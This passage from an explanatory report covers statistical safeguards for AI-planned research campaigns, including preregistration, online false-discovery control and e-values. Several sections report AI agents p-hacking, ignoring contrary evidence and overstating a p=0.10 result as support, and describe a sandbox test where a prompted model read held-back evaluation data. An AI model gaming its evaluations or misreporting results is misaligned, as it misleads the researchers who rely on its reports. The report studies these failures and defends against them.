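The final test limits the chance of a false claim, however the search was run. Because the 24 batches are new, any recipe that is no better than the standard has at most a 0.025 chance of passing. The overall chance of a false claim is the sum, over all such recipes, of the chance that the search picks the recipe times the chance that it then passes. The chances of being picked add up to at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 0.025. This argument doesn't require a list of arms, so it holds in an open space, even if the planner p-hacked in all 20 rounds.

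There are still two reasons to fix parts of the search in advance. First, a laboratory whose recipe fails could keep searching and testing others, and eventually a useless one would pass, so readers need to know how many tests there were. Second, the laboratory may want to make a claim about the search itself, such as that the planner does better than chance. The four random recipes in each round provide a comparison for this, but only if nobody can later drop the ones that happened to do well.

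The two runs of the standard catalyst in each round help distinguish better recipes from changes in the equipment over time. ICH describes a similar problem in trials that gradually assign more participants to the treatment that seems to be winning. If patients' general health improves during the trial, that treatment gets more of the healthier patients and looks better than it is. A planner also shifts its runs towards the winners over time. If the reactor's sensor slowly drifts upwards, the later recipes will seem better for no chemical reason, but the standard catalyst's results will show the same rise.

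### Do AI agents choose favourable analyses without being asked?

The protocol keeps the log out of the planner's reach because AI agents may not report their analyses faithfully. Human researchers don't always do so either. Investigators found that Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell had repeatedly sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals eventually retracted 18 of its papers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts this case and says that autonomous AI scientists also p-hack, "frequently and without human direction".

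Thomas and colleagues support this by citing *The more you automate, the less you see* (2025), by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, and *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), by Asher and colleagues, but they don't give a rate from either study. The subtitle of the second mentions sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to go along with what a user seems to want, so part of its evidence may concern agents responding to a person rather than agents left alone. Thomas and colleagues' own experiments measure how easily an analysis can go wrong when a person tunes it, so they aren't evidence of what an agent does when nobody is pushing it.

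Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of cases, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Ignoring evidence is different from p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one works, but a reader of the final report would have trouble telling them apart. It seems reasonable to design a protocol on the assumption that agents will sometimes p-hack, without assuming a particular rate.

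Outsiders often couldn't check the original runs. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined the published record of 24 research systems, most of them for computational research in AI. They found released code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. With the code alone, a reader can run the system again but can't tell which of the original runs the developers left out. The researchers also found that developers had reported checking whether results were new for only 38% of the systems, though a second reader agreed with the researchers' judgements less often about novelty than about released files.

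### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration, which means registering a plan before an experiment, relies on the data not existing yet. That condition is easy to meet in experiments on patients or catalysts. It fails when an LLM does the measuring, for example by classifying thousands of texts, because a researcher can privately try one set of instructions after another, register the one that worked, and then run it again to get much the same answers.

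Thomas and colleagues propose to register the whole analysis and then run it on the first suitable LLM released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the analysis against that model. The researcher develops the instructions on current models, then commits to those instructions, the statistical test and the criteria for which future models qualify. The criteria must be clear enough for a stranger to decide whether a given release counts.

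They tested this on two questions whose answers they knew. In the first, LLMs judged whether a person or an AI system wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available LLMs, so none should be AI-written. In the second, LLMs compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

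They tried 11 versions of the analysis on 20 models from four companies, varying the instructions, the examples and the technical settings. Small changes could change the results a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, and 13 when given them in batches of ten.

Most false effects disappeared with the next model (17 of 23, or 74%, for the reviews and 32 of 44, or 73%, for the diaries). The team also followed its own advice and registered the study in March 2026, before the last six models came out. Seven analyses had given a false effect on the last model before registration, and six of those gave none on the first model after it. Choosing an analysis strategically, such as the one that had given false effects on the most models so far, still failed to produce a false effect at least 60% of the time.

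The diary result looks less impressive beside the base rate. By a count of the published results, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and analysis crossed the 53% line. An analysis that had worked on the previous model failed 73% of the time, compared with 76% for a combination picked at random. Searching for a favourable analysis therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which is what the method is meant to achieve. But she would still have reported a false effect about a quarter of the time, because 53% is a low bar. With 100 pairs, a result needs to reach 59% to be significant at the conventional 0.05 level, and only two of the 44 did. Waiting for the next model removes the advantage of searching, but a stricter threshold is still needed to limit false effects that arise by chance.

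Using a newer model isn't enough by itself. Four of the six models released after registration still gave a false effect with at least one of the 11 analyses, so a researcher who could try the analyses on them before registering would have found a false effect. Someone registering on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible release.

The catalyst laboratory would not need any of this for its final test, because an instrument measures the methanol and the batches are new. It would if an LLM judged electron-microscope images to decide which catalysts had degraded. The laboratory would then use one fixed model version as the planner and commit to using a future version as the judge.

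### What if the laboratory tries everything first and registers afterwards?

Vaccaro offers a registration template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as a study of how LLMs negotiate. Researchers use it to specify the exact model version, the full text of the instructions, the number of retries and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If they plan to check the result on several models, they must name every model and report the results for each. The template also allows studies to proceed in stages if researchers set the decision rules in advance. One of its examples is a rule to give the agents longer background text if their accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

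To show why so much detail matters, she tested LLMs for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying choices such as the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on each other.

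Preregistration would not stop a researcher from running all 2,430 versions and then registering the best one. Some economists go further and argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, since cost no longer discourages people from trying many versions. Her template asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many instructions they tried and on which models. She accepts that people can lie, but thinks a dated record makes lying riskier.

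A disclosure that nobody can check is a weak safeguard, but this matters less when repeating the experiment produces new random variation. If the catalyst laboratory secretly rehearses its final test and registers only after a success, it gains very little, because the registered test uses new batches and a useless recipe still has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Physical rehearsals also use up metal stocks and reactor time, which an auditor could compare with the log. A computer simulation or a stored dataset, however, gives the same answer every time, so a secret rehearsal reveals the result exactly. Claims that rest on either one need new data from another source, regardless of what was registered.

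A laboratory could also register many plans privately and mention only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, existing registries partly guard against this. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a delay.

### A public record of every AI-generated hypothesis

Bisht and colleagues propose a central public repository in which AI scientists would have to register each hypothesis, in machine-readable form, before any simulation or automated laboratory test. People find preregistration tedious, but a planner could do it with one automatic request, so skipping it would be a deliberate act. The repository would also preserve failures, which journals rarely publish, and developers could train later systems on them.

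The Chalmers system would have filed 1,933 entries under this scheme and tested seven of them in the laboratory. Software can handle that many entries, but it is harder to make each one specific enough to commit anyone to a particular test. For example, the hypothesis "Cells with less arginine resist caffeine better" doesn't specify the dose, the measurement or the size of effect that would count, so an entry would also need to state the test and the decision rule.

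The number of entries would also be a poor guide to the number of distinct ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 LLMs to suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. For a set of materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones, by a measure that counts similar answers as less than one each. Ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. An agent might fill the repository with rewordings of one idea, and any correction for the number of tests would have to account for that.

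They acknowledge that it would be difficult to get laboratories to agree on a repository and use it. A laboratory could start with its own repository, since the confirmatory test needs only one dated entry that outsiders can see.

### Rehearsing the plan in simulation

Sponsors often can't prove with algebra that a complicated adaptive design keeps its error rates within limits. In those cases, ICH expects them to simulate the trial before launch. A computer generates results for imaginary patients, applies the adaptation rule and the final analysis, and records the conclusion. To estimate the Type I error probability, the sponsor repeatedly simulates the trial for a treatment with no benefit and counts how often the analysis wrongly shows one.

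ICH says it may be important to use 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario for this purpose. If the true rate is 2.5%, 1,000 repetitions would typically give an estimate between about 1.5% and 3.5%, a range too wide to show whether the design meets the limit. With 100,000, the range narrows to 2.4% to 2.6%. Fewer repetitions may be enough to estimate the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

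Each scenario is a set of assumptions, such as how much patients vary and how many drop out. The sponsor usually tries a grid of values and has to justify its range and spacing. If the error rate only rises as patients become more variable, for example, a few values are enough. Four quantities with ten values each make 10,000 scenarios, or a billion simulated trials at 100,000 per scenario, which is manageable for a simple design. Before the trial starts, the sponsor gives the regulator a report on the scenarios and simulations, including any custom code and descriptions of a few individual simulated trials.

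ICH admits that even for the simplest trial nobody can simulate every situation in which the treatment has no benefit. It expects extra justification for designs that depend on simulation to establish their Type I error rate.

A grid for the catalyst search would need far more than four quantities, because each of the 65 million recipes has its own output. The laboratory could assume that similar recipes perform similarly, which would leave far fewer scenarios, but its simulations would then not cover a metal that behaves differently from those it resembles. Metals also have no natural order that would let a few represent the rest. If the chemist can add a metal that nobody listed, the grid cannot include the recipes that use it.

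Simulation is harder when the planner is an LLM. Running 100,000 simulated searches of 20 rounds each would take two million planning rounds for a single scenario. The planner's proposals also reflect the real chemistry in its training data, so it would keep proposing copper even in a simulation where copper does nothing. Its performance there would be a poor guide to how it performs in the laboratory.

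The final test needs no such grid, because its error rate follows from the t-test and the new batches. For the search, the laboratory can at least run simulations in which every recipe performs the same as the standard catalyst, and count how often the planner reports an improvement. If the planner reports none in 200 simulated searches, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1.5% under the simulated conditions. The laboratory could also run one or two rounds in real reactors, all filled with the standard catalyst but each labeled as a different recipe.

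## Can false discoveries be controlled across thousands of hypotheses?

The catalyst laboratory's final test limits the chance of a false claim because it tests a single recipe only once. A campaign that reports fifty findings, or whose planner acts on thousands of small results, needs other safeguards. Trial statisticians began with an easier version of this problem, in which the sponsor tests only one hypothesis but has several chances to declare success.

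### Looking at the same trial more than once

Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure tablet plans five analyses and will stop at the first one that shows a significant difference. Each analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tablet does nothing. The sponsor calls a difference significant if p is below 0.05. (This counts differences in either direction, so it matches the 0.025 limit for errors in the tablet's favour.) One analysis of an inert tablet has a 5% chance of a false positive, and each further analysis raises the overall chance.

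Two equally spaced looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive to 8.3%, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2023). *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives 14.2% for five looks, 37.4% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. Ten looks raise it to nearly 20% in an example that the statistician Klim McPherson published in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Five independent tests would raise it to 22.6%, more than five looks do, because each look reuses the earlier data and the results therefore tend to agree.

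A planner can repeat the analysis after every measurement, and even a thousand repeats would take almost no computing time. If it keeps measuring a useless catalyst and stops only when p falls below 0.05, it will eventually get a false positive.

Group-sequential designs prevent this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. In McPherson's example, requiring p to be below 0.0107 at each of the ten looks brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Statisticians often express the requirement as a threshold for the test statistic Z, which has to exceed 1.96 in a trial with a single analysis. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe two common sets of thresholds, which work out as follows for five looks:

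| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop a trial early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which are almost impossible to pass at the first look. But O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is close to 1.96, so a trial that uses their method needs hardly any extra participants.

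The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo, used O'Brien and Fleming's method with seven planned looks at the data. At the sixth look, the statistic comparing deaths in the two arms was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the thresholds assume equal amounts of new data between looks, but the monitoring committee had met when its members were available.

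Lan and DeMets responded with the alpha-spending function. The sponsor decides beforehand how much of the 5% the trial may have spent by the time it has collected any given fraction t of its data. A function that imitates Pocock's thresholds is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

which allows 3.1% by the halfway point. One that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's allows only 0.6% by then. At each look, statisticians work out the threshold that spends exactly the newly available amount, so nobody has to fix the number or the dates of the looks in advance. A committee could still cheat by adding looks whenever the results came close to the threshold. In the worst case this doubles the error rate, but DeMets and Lan report that it makes little difference with the commonly used functions.

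A laboratory could use alpha spending unchanged for the final test of one candidate, provided it set the maximum number of batches beforehand and did not choose when to look at the data based on the results. Alpha spending corrects only for repeated looks, so a campaign that also tests many candidates has to correct for their number as well.

### False positives among 2,000 candidates

If a laboratory runs independent tests on m useless candidates at level α, the chance of at least one false positive is

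1 − (1 − α)^m

With an α of 0.05, this comes to 64% for 20 candidates and more than 99% for 100.

Suppose a laboratory runs a campaign testing 2,000 candidates, of which 40 really beat the standard. It gives each candidate a one-sided test for improvement, with an α of 0.05 and 80% power. On average, the campaign will produce 32 true positives from the 40 effective candidates and 98 false positives from the other 1,960. About three-quarters of the apparent discoveries will then be false, even though each test has the error rate it was designed to have.

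The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Each candidate then needs a p-value below 0.000025, and the chance of even one false positive stays under 5%. But power falls from 80% to about 6% if the measurements follow a normal distribution, so the laboratory would find only about two of its 40 effective candidates.

A regulator deciding on a medicine has good reason to be this strict, because patients will take it. A false lead in a campaign often costs no more than another test. It therefore makes sense for a campaign to limit the proportion of its discoveries that are false, instead of the chance of having any. If R is the number of reported discoveries and V is the number of those that are false, the false discovery rate is

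FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

where E means the average over many repetitions of the campaign, and the maximum avoids dividing by zero when there are no discoveries.

The best-known method for controlling the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most α times its rank, divided by m. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as discoveries. In the example, an FDR limit of 5% would let the laboratory find about five of the 40 effective candidates instead of two. But the procedure also requires all the p-values before any result can be declared a discovery. A planner has to decide after each round, and in an open space nobody knows what m will be.

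### LORD, an error budget that discoveries refill

LORD, which stands for Levels based On Recent Discovery, decides on each hypothesis as it arrives. Javanmard and Montanari introduced it in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016). The laboratory starts with a small budget for error, spends a little of it on every test, and earns some back with every discovery. The threshold for test number t is

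α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_{t−τ}

where W₀ is the starting budget, which must be less than α. The sum covers all earlier discoveries, and τ is the position of each one in the sequence. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on shrink gradually and add up to 1.

The formula limits false discoveries because the weights limit the total spending. The first term can never add up to more than W₀, however long the campaign runs, and each discovery can add at most α − W₀. After R discoveries the thresholds therefore add up to at most W₀ + R(α − W₀), which is never more than α × max(R, 1). A useless candidate passes its test with a probability equal to its threshold, so the expected number of false discoveries can't exceed the expected total of the thresholds. It follows that

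E[V] ≤ α × E[max(R, 1)]

This means that the average number of false discoveries is at most α times the average number of discoveries. Showing that the average ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries stays below α takes a longer proof, which Javanmard and Montanari give for independent p-values.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses LORD to keep AI systems from reporting chance results. In its running example, an AI system proposes five ways to improve a wine classifier. The target α is 0.05, W₀ is 0.005, and the p-values are made up to show how the rule works.

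| Test | Proposed change | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New kernel (a way of comparing wines) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescale the measurements | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Adjust a penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Drop some measurements | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first two weights are about 0.0535 and 0.0116. With no discoveries yet, the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027, and the first change passes. That discovery adds 0.045 × 0.0535 to the second threshold, which rises about ninefold to 0.00247. The second change fails, though it would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05. For the third test, the first discovery adds only 0.045 × 0.0116, and the threshold drops to 0.00057. The third change passes, which raises the threshold again for the fourth.

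Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Testing every hypothesis at 0.05 found 64% of the true effects (about 128 of 200) along with about 90 false ones, for an FDR of 41%. LORD found only 29% of the true effects (58 of 200), but it made fewer than one false discovery on average, for an FDR of 1.1%.

LORD was much stricter than its 5% target required, partly because it reserves some of its budget for an unlimited number of future tests. With the weights in this simulation, a campaign would have used only 38% of its starting budget after 10,000 tests. Newer rules such as SAFFRON waste less of the budget. SAFFRON estimates how many of the hypotheses are false from the number of large p-values so far, and uses its budget faster if most hypotheses seem to be true. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of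 Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated system that uses SAFFRON to keep a running list of confirmed changes in a language model's behaviour.

### Keeping the data away from the AI system's code

LORD takes p-values as given, so it can't help if they are wrong. Suppose an AI system trains a program to classify wines, then tests it on the same wines. The program will do well on the test, and its p-value will be tiny, even if it would fail on new wines.

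In Sargsyan's design, the AI system writes only the code for the improvement. A separate program, written beforehand, holds back some of the data, runs the statistical test and compares the p-value with LORD's threshold. This program can't run a test without updating the budget. The design also includes a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the held-back files do not exist.

To test the sandbox, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the held-back file was. Some prompts gave ordinary instructions, while others rewarded the model only for accuracy on the held-back data and told it to load any such data it could find. All 99 working programs written under the second kind of prompt read the file when there was no sandbox, and none could read it from inside one. None of the 100 programs written under ordinary instructions tried to read it. The experiment is good evidence that the sandbox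 works, but it is poor evidence of how often a model would cheat without being told to. Sargsyan tested the sandbox separately and had not yet connected it to the main system. The sandbox also can't protect public data, which a program could get from elsewhere.

LORD's guarantee also depends on the statistical test used. Sargsyan's system originally used a t-test that treated thirty overlapping portions of the same data as independent. When there was no real difference, the test found one 37% of the time. The system now uses a permutation test, which randomly swaps the results of the old and new programs to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. This test gave false positives 4.9% of the time, in line with its 5% level.

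On the real wine data, the t-test produced three "discoveries" that passed even LORD's strict thresholds, and the permutation test produced none. One of the three changes, rescaling the measurements, does help, but the permutation test had too little data to detect it. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-back examples per hypothesis, the same system found all three real improvements and no false ones.

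AI agents can't yet be trusted to make these choices alone. *Fisher-R1* (2026) compares agents' analyses with reference analyses of real scientific data and reports that agents may make subtle errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. An error like the overlapping t-test would be hard to spot in a log of thousands of p-values.

### E-values and POPPER

LORD tests each hypothesis once. Scientists often want to collect several kinds of evidence about the same hypothesis and stop when they have enough, which brings back the problem of repeated looks. E-values let them do this without planning the number of looks in advance.

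An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that there is an effect. If there isn't, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance of ending up with $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be more than $1. In general, the chance of reaching 1/α is at most α. The gambler can put all the money on each new bet, which means multiplying the e-values together, and this limit still holds whenever the gambler stops.

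Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system on this principle and named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One LLM agent takes a broad hypothesis and proposes a measurable consequence of it. A second agent tests this consequence and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value with the formula

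e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ at ½, this becomes 1/(2√p).

In one example, POPPER examined whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The agents' first test, for physical interactions between the relevant proteins, gave a p-value of 1, which halved the starting total from 1 to 0.5. The second, for a correlation in gene activity across tissues, gave a p-value of 0.0088, which multiplied the total by 5.3 to give 2.67. The third test failed to run. The last, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047, and the published total rose to 30.78. (This fits the formula only if the failed test also halved the total.) The total exceeded the threshold of 10 set by an α of 0.1, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

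To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of real data so that no true relationship remained. With α at 0.1, POPPER's error rate on three sets of hypotheses was between 8.2% and 10.3%, and it confirmed 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the team treated as true. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that assumes they are independent, had error rates of 17% to 31% in the same system. On one set, nine computational biologists got results similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. With only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

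The guarantee has three conditions:

1. If the broad hypothesis is false, the effect being tested must be absent too. Someone might test whether ZAP70 is active in immune cells at all. It is, but this would be so even if it had no influence on interleukin-2.
2. The agents must choose each test without having seen the data it will use. POPPER's design agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns.
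3. The decision to stop can depend only on data already collected.

Only the last of these is easy to guarantee, because a program can enforce it. For the first, POPPER relies on another LLM to reject irrelevant tests. Without this check, the error rate rose to 34% on one set and 30% on another. With the check but a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate reached 78% on one set. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably judge relevance better, but the guarantee still depends on an LLM's judgement.

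POPPER also limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. If it tested the 1,960 useless candidates from the earlier example with α at 0.1, it could accept up to 196 of them.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used e-values to control the false discovery rate across many hypotheses. Its experiments looked for patterns in the output of AI models, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. When LLM agents decided for themselves what counted as a pattern, between about 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but the agents then made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

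This procedure needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high reduces statistical power. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number actually tested. With DISCO, the system that picks the next hypothesis receives only a rough measure of the evidence for each one, and it must stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods while keeping the FDR near its target. This looks useful for an open space, though a planner that relies on detailed results to choose its next experiment would have to give some of them up.

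### Where the guarantees fail

Laboratory tests are often not independent. Suppose all the candidates on a plate share one control, measured as precisely as each candidate, and the control reads two standard errors too low. Every candidate then looks better than it is, and a useless one has a 37% chance of passing a test at 0.05. The error rate may still average 5% over many plates, but this plate could produce dozens of false discoveries.

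LORD tolerates some dependence of this kind. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) shows that it still controls the FDR if only nearby tests are dependent and their p-values, roughly speaking, tend to rise and fall together. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes a version by Javanmard and Montanari that allows any kind of dependence. This version requires the weights to shrink faster, with an extra factor that reaches nearly eight by the thousandth test.

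The e-value procedure works under any dependence without modification, but it can be very strict. For a campaign of 2,000 hypotheses to report ten discoveries at an FDR of 5%, each discovery needs an e-value of at least 4,000. Under POPPER's conversion, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000000016. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would require a p-value of at most 0.00025.

Reusing data is a separate source of false discoveries. If a planner picks its next hypothesis because of a pattern in some data, testing the hypothesis on the same data will confirm the pattern whether or not it is real. Sargsyan's system avoids this by setting aside separate data for each hypothesis, but that requires a lot of data. With 10,000 held-back examples and 2,000 hypotheses, each test would get five examples. Madras and colleagues list reused data and hypotheses that change during testing among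 the open problems. A physical laboratory has less of this problem because each new batch provides new data.

Every method also assumes that every test is included. If a planner tries twenty analyses and submits only the lowest p-value to LORD, LORD counts one test instead of twenty. Registering the plan helps only if outsiders can compare it with a complete log.

Agents may also report a verdict that their numbers don't support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes how researchers told two coding agents to choose whichever defensible analysis best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, differences small enough to be chance. But the first agent's verdict changed, and in one run it counted a result with a p-value of 0.10 as support. Having a program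 compare the p-value with the threshold, as Sargsyan's does, would prevent this.

Finally, a long run without discoveries can leave a campaign almost unable to make one. With the settings in Sargsyan's example, LORD's threshold after 1,000 failures is about 0.0000002, so even an effective candidate tested then will nearly always fail. Testing the most promising hypotheses first can reduce this problem, and most planners try to do that anyway.

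### Testing the winners again

Many laboratories can avoid much of this difficulty by repeating their tests. In the campaign with 2,000 candidates, the first test produced 32 true and 98 false positives. If the laboratory makes fresh samples of all 130 and tests them again in the same way, 80% of the true positives and 5% of the false ones will pass, leaving about 26 true and 5 false. A second retest leaves about 20 true and 0.25 false.

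| | True positives | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 32 | 98 | 75% |
| After one retest | 26 | 5 | 16% |
| After two retests | 20 | 0.25 | 1% |

The two retests add about 160 tests, or 8%, to the original 2,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also lets through about 0.25 false positives in this example but finds only five effective candidates. Retesting finds four times as many with the same number of false positives because it uses the extra measurements on the candidates that need them.

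Repeating a confirmatory trial takes hundreds of new participants and perhaps years, and it may be unethical to give people a placebo once there is good evidence that the drug works. A laboratory that makes its samples in an afternoon can repeat its experiments much more easily. For many campaigns, a rule such as "retest every hit twice on fresh samples" would do more good than a sophisticated statistical correction.

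The result depends on how many candidates are effective. If only four of the 2,000 were, the campaign would end with about two true positives and 0.25 false ones, so about 11% of its discoveries would be false. The laboratory must also apply the rule in one direction only, because a planner that retests failed candidates but not successful ones is again taking repeated looks.

Retests also remove only errors due to chance. A compound that glows by itself would pass every retest on the same instrument.

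### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

The highest measurements in a campaign are partly due to luck, as with the better-looking dose in the two-dose trial, so even a real discovery usually looks bigger than it is. ICH notes in its E20 draft, published by FDA, that this also happens when a trial selects a treatment using an outcome that merely predicts the primary endpoint. Stopping a trial early for success has a similar effect, because trials stop when the data look unusually good.

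In the campaign with 2,000 candidates, each effective one has a true effect of about 2.5 standard errors, which gives the test 80% power. The best-looking of the 40 effective candidates would typically measure about 4.6 standard errors, nearly twice its true effect. The best-looking useless candidate would measure about 3.4, higher than most of the effective ones.

Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse. An effective candidate that passes the ordinary test at 0.05 overstates its effect by about 14% on average. One that passes the Bonferroni threshold overstates it by about 80%, because passing required a lot of luck. A laboratory that is careful about false positives can therefore publish a list of nearly all real candidates with nearly all of their effects overstated. This matters if a company is deciding whether a better catalyst is worth the cost of a new factory.

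The remedy is to estimate the effect from measurements that played no part in the selection. A retest provides these only if the laboratory reports the result whether or not the candidate passes. If the laboratory drops candidates that fail, the survivors' retest results are also too high, so it should measure the survivors again and publish whatever it finds.

### Two precedents from genetics and particle physics

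Geneticists ran very large searches long before AI systems planned them, looking for links between diseases and millions of small differences in people's DNA. Many of these differences are inherited together, so the common ones amount to about a million independent tests in people of European ancestry. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 0.00000005, which became the standard threshold for genome-wide significance. Before geneticists adopted such strict thresholds, they usually tested a few favoured genes at a time, and later studies failed to confirm many of the links they reported. They now generally also check for each link in a separate group of people.

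Particle physicists claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations (five sigma) above what they would expect without a new particle. If there is no new particle, the chance of such a result is about 1 in 3.5 million. The threshold is a convention rather than a calculation from the number of tests, but it partly allows for the look-elsewhere effect, the tendency of a search across many possible masses to find a bump somewhere by chance. In 2015, both large detectors at CERN's collider recorded signs of a new particle, one at more than three sigma. After allowing for the look-elsewhere effect, the stronger signal was only about two sigma, and it vanished with more data.

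Thresholds this strict would give AI-planned campaigns some protection against unlogged tests. A planner could secretly test a million useless candidates at the genome-wide threshold and still have only about a 5% chance of a false positive. But to keep 80% power, each test would need about five times as many measurements as a test at 0.05. The genome-wide threshold also depends on the human genome having a limited number of common differences. An open hypothesis space has no such limit, so a campaign would have to choose its threshold by convention, as physicists did.

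Neither field relies on its threshold alone. The two detectors that found the Higgs boson in 2012 had separate teams and different designs, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. In 2011, by contrast, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result was significant at about six sigma, but a loose fibre-optic cable had caused it.

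## Who should judge the results when the planner also chooses the measurements?

The loose cable at OPERA distorted every measurement in the same direction, so measuring more neutrinos would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Nobody had picked that cable for its effect on the result, but an AI planner that chooses its own measurements could come to rely on a faulty measurement because it makes the candidates look good.

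Clinical trials guard against this by limiting what a sponsor can decide and what it can see. A sponsor has to fix its primary endpoint in advance so that it can't pick whichever outcome turns out best. It sometimes has a good reason to change the endpoint partway, such as new research showing that the original one means little. The change doesn't raise the Type I error rate if whoever makes it doesn't know how the arms compare, which is one reason to withhold interim results from sponsors.

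Even with a fixed endpoint, someone has to judge, for example, whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack. Trials therefore often give such cases to blinded assessors.

An AI planner needs interim results to choose the next experiment. But a laboratory can stop it from choosing the measure of its own success, and can have someone else judge the results.

### Heart drugs that succeeded on the wrong measure

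Even a fixed and blinded endpoint can be the wrong one. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Blood pressure is a surrogate, since people take blood pressure tablets to avoid strokes and heart attacks.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by taking patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigning them to an active drug or a placebo, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

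The investigators found these patients by giving everyone a drug before randomisation and keeping those who responded, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Veeva. Every patient who entered the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug, as measured by the surrogate.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators had stopped both drugs in April 1989. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to try to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. That part of the trial also stopped early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

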